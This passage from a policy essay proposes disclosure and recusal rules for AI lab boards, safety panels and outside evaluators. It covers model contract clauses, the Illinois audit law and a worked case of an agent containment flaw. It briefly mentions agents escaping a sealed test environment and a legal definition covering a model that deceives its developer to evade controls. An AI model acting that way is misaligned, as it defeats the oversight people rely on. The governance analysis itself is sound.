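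A standing recusal avoids this. If she leaves for every item about the cloud company from the day she joins, the others learn nothing new from her absence, and the chance stays at 5%. METR relies on the same principle when it gives reporters one answer whether or not it has something to hide. But the panel loses her knowledge of cloud security even in the quarters when she has no secret. The recusal must also cover a topic broader than any likely secret. If it covered only "break-ins at the cloud company", colleagues would still watch for that item to appear on the agenda. If the topic is so broad that she misses most of the panel's work, she should not be on the panel.

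Standing recusals depend on early declarations. When a member is appointed, she may have no secret to keep yet, so naming the cloud company reveals only the relationship. Later changes are harder to hide, but she can report them on fixed dates when every member reports, even if nothing has changed. This conceals exactly when a new duty arose, though not that one has arisen. It does not help if the new client insists on keeping the relationship itself secret, as a takeover bidder might.

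In that case an intermediary, such as an outside lawyer, can receive the declaration, compare it with the agenda and tell the chair which items the member will miss, without saying why. The dice experiments offer some support for this. People were far less likely to follow bad advice when an outside source privately told them of the adviser's interest than when the adviser told them herself. The chair would learn less than those people did, but would not have to judge a colleague's honesty in her presence.

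An intermediary cannot stop colleagues from noticing that a member is absent, so unexplained absences need to be common enough to seem ordinary. For example, a panel could have the intermediary assign each item to only some of its members.

Telling an intermediary is also a disclosure. Many confidentiality agreements let the signer consult her own lawyer, but that exception may not cover a lawyer who works for the panel. The member would need consent from the party owed secrecy, preferably before there is anything to report. The intermediary should promise the member confidentiality, and the panel should agree that she won't pass on what she learns. Otherwise she would face the same conflict of duties as the member, and a court might treat the panel as knowing the secret.

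## Proposed disclosure rules for AI lab boards, safety panels and evaluators

A governing body can combine early declarations, standing recusals and a trusted intermediary in a single procedure. The procedure and model clauses below are proposals based on the cases, and no law or lab policy requires all of them. They work best for a body that is still choosing its members and writing its contracts, because a member has fewer good options once she knows a relevant secret.

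### One procedure for all three bodies

The same seven steps would apply to directors, panel members and evaluators:

1. Before appointment, a candidate declares every duty of confidentiality that could bear on the body's work. She states at least that the duty exists and what kind of matter it covers. There is usually no urgent secret to guess at that point, and either side can walk away cheaply.
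2. She asks the party owed secrecy for permission to name it, because a body can rarely spot a conflict without the name. English courts sometimes infer an arbitrator's permission from the customs of her trade, but AI labs have no settled custom, so she should get it in writing.
3. If the body finds a conflict, or still cannot judge whether there is one, she stays out of a fixed subject from her first day. A recusal that begins only when a secret arises can reveal the secret.
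4. If she would miss more than about a third of the body's work, she declines the appointment or resigns. An arbitrator who cannot make a necessary disclosure must also turn the new case down. The fraction is arbitrary, but without a limit she could remain a member in name only.
5. Every member renews her declaration on the same four dates each year, even if nothing has changed. Shivon Zilis's tie to Musk grew closer while she was on OpenAI's board, and routine updates would have given her an occasion to report it.
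6. Declarations go to a confidential recipient, normally an outside lawyer, who promises each member secrecy. The lawyer compares them with the agenda and tells the chair which items each member will miss.
7. While serving, no member signs a new confidentiality agreement that forbids limited disclosure. Such a promise creates a conflict that she could have avoided and prevents the body from finding out about it.

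The body should decide in advance how it will respond to each kind of declaration, because even expert reviewers tend to ignore a conflict when nobody has told them what to do about it. The member can explain her situation, but the chair should make the decision, on the lawyer's advice. If the conflict is the chair's own, a deputy should decide instead.

Some candidates have already signed agreements that forbid them to mention the agreement itself. Each could ask for a release, but a lab could make these requests unnecessary by announcing that anyone who has tested its models may say so. The lab would give up very little, because the announcement would not permit anyone to disclose their findings.

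### Directors with ties to rivals, investors and governments

A director should not work for a competing AI lab, because she would have to recuse herself from nearly everything. If someone very close to her starts a competitor, she should resign as soon as she learns of it.

A board member nominated by an investment fund needs a narrower rule. The fund may hold stakes in several labs, so she should declare those holdings and stay out of discussions about the other labs. When she joins, the lab and the fund should also agree on what she may report back. Otherwise, she may learn the limits only when the fund asks about something the board considers secret.

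Customers and suppliers can raise the same problem. Bret Taylor chairs both of OpenAI's boards and is chief executive of Sierra. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page highly critical of OpenAI, notes that Sierra is also one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners". Taylor would normally owe Sierra secrecy about its plans, including any plan to buy models from one of OpenAI's competitors. The other directors know about his job, so they already have the third level of disclosure. That is enough for them to keep him out of every decision about the terms OpenAI offers Sierra and similar partners, whether or not he is keeping a secret at the time.

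### Paul Christiano's two roles

Board members who work for a government may also owe it secrecy. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has worked on evaluating leading AI models, including for abilities that matter to national security.

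According to a footnote to the announcement, as a government adviser he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This is a good example of a standing recusal because it is public, began with the appointment, and is broad enough that nobody can learn anything from his absence on a given day. It also protects OpenAI's competitors, whose unreleased models he would otherwise keep seeing.

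The footnote covers only his duties to the government, not what he should tell OpenAI about things he learned earlier in government. Suppose the committee is deciding whether a safeguard is strong enough, and he knows that government testers defeated a similar one at another lab. He could not simply tell the committee, because a federal statute makes it a crime for government employees to reveal companies' trade secrets without legal authority, and OpenAI cannot waive it.

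Under the proposed procedure, a committee member who holds confidential results from other developers' models would say so at the start and name the subjects they cover. The committee would then get a second opinion on those subjects and would not treat the member's silence as reassurance. A member who knew a specific confidential fact that bore directly on a decision would take no part in that decision.

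He should not have to stay out of every discussion of safeguards, though, because the committee needs his expertise. The law of confidence generally lets people use the skill and general knowledge they gained in earlier work, but not particular secrets. The two are hard to tell apart, so the outside lawyer should help him.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano writes that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He does not discuss his government role in the statement. OpenAI has published what he will do in that role when his government work involves OpenAI. It could apply his standard by also publishing what he will do on its committee when his government work is relevant.

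Members should also regularly update their disclosures of government ties, because an agency's name may not show who receives their reports. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that officials at what appears to be the same centre, under a new name, were asked to report informally to a White House office. Nothing in the report suggests that Christiano was involved. But a director who advises a government body should disclose which office she actually reports to, and update the disclosure if that changes.

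### Directors shared by OpenAI's Foundation and company

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general gave the Foundation a year to add one more director who served only the nonprofit. Christiano's appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The campaigners call this the bare minimum, and the agreement did require only one more such director. But the overlap between the boards does not by itself show that the shared directors have neglected the Foundation's mission.

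A shared director usually has no secrets to keep from either side, because a parent organisation is entitled to know a great deal about a company it controls. Problems arise when the two organisations disagree. Suppose the Foundation's safety committee wants to delay a profitable model, and the company's board takes legal advice on how to resist. Nine shared directors hear that advice in confidence and then join the Foundation's discussion of the same dispute.

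In *Weinberger*, the Delaware Supreme Court expected directors in this position to abstain completely or leave the matter to an independent negotiating structure. If all nine abstained, the Foundation would have only Christiano and Kolter left, and both sit on the committee whose decision the company was resisting. Christiano would also have to leave the company's meetings on the subject, because observers hear its confidential information too.

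The company could agree in writing that shared directors may tell the Foundation anything they learn about the safety or security of the company's models. They would then need to withhold only a few things, such as the company's legal advice on a dispute with the Foundation. The Foundation could also appoint at least three more directors who serve it alone, so that a small independent group could handle such disputes. Those directors would know less about the business, but the company's written consent would let the shared directors inform them.

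OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. Anthropic describes the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, as financially disinterested. Neither statement covers what someone must disclose when she owes secrecy to someone else, and a person with no money at stake can still have conflicting duties. Both companies should publish a rule on this, along with a list of each director's other positions.

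### Panel members who advise several labs

A safety panel usually wants part-time experts, and the best ones may advise several labs. A ban on outside work would exclude many of them and favour people with a single client, who may be more biased than those with several.

Panel members should declare every lab they have worked with in the past two years, paid or unpaid, and the panel should publish the names and dates. Unpaid work is included because a volunteer can owe as much secrecy as a consultant. The two-year limit is a compromise, since secrecy obligations can last much longer but most test results become outdated. Members should also declare any older secrecy agreement that still covers something the panel is likely to discuss.

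Panels should appoint at least two people with knowledge of each major subject, so that the panel still has an expert if one of them leaves a meeting. The outside lawyer should also check for conflicts before the panel sends out its papers, because a member who has already read a lab's plans cannot undo that by leaving the meeting.

Paying panel members by the meeting also gives them a reason to hide conflicts, much as an arbitrator who makes a disclosure may lose a fee. It would be better to pay each member a yearly sum that does not fall when she recuses herself, and to pay her for the rest of the year if a conflict forces her to resign. A few members might then take on conflicts carelessly, but that would harm the lab far less than a hidden conflict would.

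### What evaluators should disclose

Before anyone agrees to contribute to a test, the evaluator should tell them who is paying for it, who will own it and who will see the answers. Epoch did not consistently give FrontierMath's contributors this information, partly because of a contract it had signed. An evaluator should therefore refuse any contract that would stop it from giving contributors this information.

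For readers, each published evaluation should include a short statement that covers:

- who funded the work, including any free use of models
- which models, records and staff the evaluator could see, and who chose them
- what the lab could remove before publication
- whether it removed anything that would change a reader's confidence in the conclusions

The evaluator should agree on this wording with the lab before starting work. If the lab objects to one of the points, the evaluator can refuse more easily at that stage than after months of testing.

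Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research. Evaluators can answer part of this criticism by disclosing their main donors and their leaders' outside positions. They should not have to disclose their employees' beliefs, which involve neither payment nor a promise of secrecy.

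Before each lab signs a contract, the evaluator should also tell the lab that it holds other labs' secrets and will not share them except through an agreed procedure. The evaluator should include the same list of systems it will not vouch for in every contract, because differences between the lists could reveal what it had found.

### Audits under Illinois law

Current law deals mainly with an evaluator's financial independence. The strictest American example is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. From January 1, 2028, it will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must check whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, including following its own published safety framework.

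Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make any payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The audit report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and disclose any its staff have. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation.

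These rules are stronger than those in California and New York, the other two states with similar laws. Neither state requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers there must describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment". OpenAI has since urged California to add independent audits to its law.

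The Illinois Act does not expressly cover an auditor who owes secrecy to another lab. She may have no financial interest in either company, and she could argue that the words "conflicts of interest" do not cover a conflict of duties. If she must report the conflict, her agreement with the other lab may forbid her to name that lab. The Act lets the audited developer redact its own trade secrets but has no similar exception for another company's. The simplest solution is for every lab to let its auditors name it when they report such conflicts.

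The Act also lets a developer impose confidentiality on its auditor, and the audit provisions make no exception for a danger at another developer. The whistleblower section protects certain employees of the developer, but not outside advisers, auditors, or directors who are not employees. The Act does have a good rule on redactions, which evaluators could adopt for their own reports. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction.

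### The White House Accord and the EU code

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

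The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026. The White House said they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by January 31, 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Mascellino's account of the accord includes no test for an auditor's independence and no rule on what an auditor may withhold. Two people in the audit business have asked for clearer rules. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, asks in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (2026) who will audit the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by a working auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both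 would profit from a larger market for accredited audits, but the point about undercutting is sound, because a lab can hire whichever auditor asks for the least if independence has no agreed meaning.

The companies are signing these contracts now, so they could include disclosure terms without waiting for a new law. The board committees should receive the auditors' declarations before their first meeting, and the auditors should know which directors have ties to other labs. OpenAI would have to decide whether a director who sits on both of its boards is independent enough for the job.

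The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. An evaluator can be fully independent of the lab it is testing and still owe secrecy to that lab's competitor, so a declaration would be useful here too. But if strict conflict rules disqualified too many evaluators, more companies could qualify for the second exception, leaving some models with no outside test.

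A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu proposes a whistleblower channel with clear rules on disclosing trade secrets. The channel would help people report to officials, but would not let one lab warn another.

Labs may soon have a better place to send such warnings. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. If the standards body is created, it could receive reports of flaws that several labs may share. Until then, labs could use the Frontier Model Forum, which already runs an information-sharing agreement, although its members are AI companies and it may not reach every lab at risk.

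### Three model clauses

Lawyers would need to adapt these drafts to each contract and country. The first belongs in the terms of appointment for a director, panel member or evaluator:

> *Declarations.* Before appointment and on four fixed dates each year, the member will tell the confidential recipient about every duty of confidentiality that could reasonably affect her work here. She will state what kind of matter each duty covers and, if she is free to do so, to whom she owes it. She will report any new duty to the recipient within five working days. She need not disclose the protected information, but she must not give advice or assurances that would be misleading in light of it.

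The second-to-last requirement lets the outside lawyer act quickly, while other members see changes only on the fixed dates. The last sentence limits what the body can expect to be told. This limit must be explicit because English courts will not readily assume that a client has agreed to be told less. The sentence's final words stop the member from using the limit to mislead the body, as Kelly's estate agent may have done.

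The second clause belongs in any confidentiality agreement that a lab asks an outside expert or evaluator to sign:

> *Limited disclosure.* This agreement does not prevent the signer from disclosing its existence, the company's name and the general kind of matter it covers to a body she serves or to that body's confidential recipient. She will require anyone she tells to use this information only to manage her conflicts.

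A lab that uses this wording consents before there is any secret to protect. The restriction on use follows the English rule for arbitrators' disclosures. If a panel publishes its members' ties, the lab should agree to that separately.

The third clause creates a route for dangers that may affect several labs:

> *Shared dangers.* If the signer reasonably believes that a flaw found under this agreement could cause serious harm at another developer, she will tell the company in writing. The company then has 14 days to warn the developers at risk, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. If the company does not warn them in time, the signer may give [named body] enough information to test for the flaw. She will not name the company or reveal its model weights, training methods or customers' data.

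Security researchers already use deadlines like these. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, but only seven days if attackers are already using it. The 14-day limit is shorter than the normal 90 days because the warning goes to one trusted body rather than the public. The 24-hour limit matches the time Illinois will give developers to tell the authorities about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

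The company keeps the first chance to issue the warning, and it can hide its own involvement by having the maker of the faulty software issue it. But the company cannot prevent the warning, which makes this clause the hardest of the three to negotiate.

### A flaw that two labs may share

Suppose a computer security researcher joins lab A's safety panel in January. She also tests AI agents for lab B without pay, under an agreement that includes the necessary model clauses. She tells the panel's lawyer that she owes lab B secrecy about containment (keeping agents inside a sealed test environment). The panel expects to consider twelve subjects that year. Two concern containment, and she agrees to stay out of both. She can still do the job, because she will miss only a sixth of the panel's work.

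In May she discovers that lab B's agents can reach the internet from an environment that is supposed to be sealed. The cause is a default setting in a free software package that many companies use. She doesn't know whether lab A uses the package, but she thinks it probably does. Lab A's panel will review containment in June.

If she asked lab A whether it uses the package, or encouraged a colleague to ask, she would show lab A exactly where to look. That would reveal lab B's secret almost as clearly as a direct warning.

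Instead, she writes to lab B that the flaw could endanger other developers. She does not mention the June review, which is lab A's secret. Lab B already knows that she advises lab A, so it learns little from her request. Lab B now has 14 days. Ideally, it reports the problem to the package's maintainers, who send a corrected version to every user. Lab A is then protected without learning that lab B had a problem.

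If lab B does nothing, she can send the named body a description of the faulty setting and a way to test for it. The body then asks all the developers it can reach to check their systems. Some people at lab A may guess where the warning came from, since there are few leading labs and they know she works with lab B. The clause makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. In June she misses the containment review, as everyone has expected since January.

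If her agreement with lab B lacks the third clause and lab B refuses to help, she cannot warn lab A without breaking her promise, unless a legal exception for wrongdoing or public danger applies. She should ask her own lawyer whether one does. The Illinois Act will let members of the public report a "critical safety incident", but the definition mostly requires harm that has already happened. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A bad default setting that has not hurt anyone would probably not count.

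Even if the flaw did count, the Act does not require Illinois officials to warn other labs, though they could pass the report to other government bodies. They will publish combined, anonymous information about incidents each year from 2029, which would be too late for the June review.

The researcher's declaration still gives lab A some protection. Lab A knows that she cannot advise on containment, so it can ask another expert to examine the system, and that person may find the flaw independently. But if nobody finds it, lab A will go ahead with an environment that she has good reason to think is unsafe, whether or not she resigns. A careful declaration can keep her from misleading the panel, but she can warn it only if lab B consents or a legal exception applies.

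The case is also harder if her work for lab B covered a different subject and she came across the containment problem by accident. A new recusal in June would then attract attention. She should tell the panel's lawyer that she now has a duty concerning containment, and the lawyer could ask the chair to move the item to a later meeting. Panels reschedule items often enough that a delay would reveal less than a recusal.

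### Objections to the proposals

The people who know the most about a subject often have the most conflicts, so rules that push them out could leave a panel independent but uninformed. The procedure reduces this risk by excluding members only from the subjects on which they have a conflict, but this does not help when every expert on a subject has one. In that case the panel should record why it needs a conflicted member, take her evidence in writing and ask her to leave before it deliberates. It should read her evidence alongside someone else's, since people correct for a biased adviser better when they hear both opinions at once. This exception should be rare, because granting it routinely would defeat the purpose of the conflict rule.

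Privacy is a more serious objection for directors than for evaluators. A member may owe secrecy about her health, her family or another person's safety. Telling an outside lawyer is still intrusive, though less so than telling a board, and Zilis might reasonably have hesitated to tell anyone whose job was to protect OpenAI. The lawyer needs to know only that she has a close personal tie to Musk, and should write down nothing more. If Musk refused to allow even that, she would have to give up the seat, because otherwise she alone would decide whether the tie matters.

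A list of everyone's secrecy duties would also be a target for theft. METR takes confidentiality unusually seriously, and it still exposed sensitive data by accident. The lawyer should record the subject and the other party's name but never the secret, and delete the record when it is no longer needed. The named body in the third clause poses a greater risk because it would receive descriptions of flaws, which can help an attacker. It should send each warning straight to the labs' security staff and keep no list of unfixed flaws. Some risk remains, but attackers may find a common flaw on their own, and labs cannot fix it if nobody has warned them.

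The objection that labs will refuse access is the strongest, because most outside testing still depends on their permission. If one evaluator insists on all three clauses, a lab can hire another that doesn't. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

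Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all adopted the same terms. The companies that signed the White House Accord have also promised to hire an evaluator, and from 2028 the largest developers covered by the Illinois Act will have to. But they will still be able to choose whom they hire and impose secrecy. Illinois could restrict that secrecy by requiring every audit contract to allow limited disclosure and warnings about shared dangers.

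Until a law requires this, evaluators should turn down work from a lab that refuses the first two clauses, since these place almost no burden on it. A lab has a more understandable reason to resist the third, and an evaluator that declined the work over it might leave the lab's models with no outside test. The evaluator could accept the work without that clause, provided that it could tell its other clients and the public that the lab had refused.
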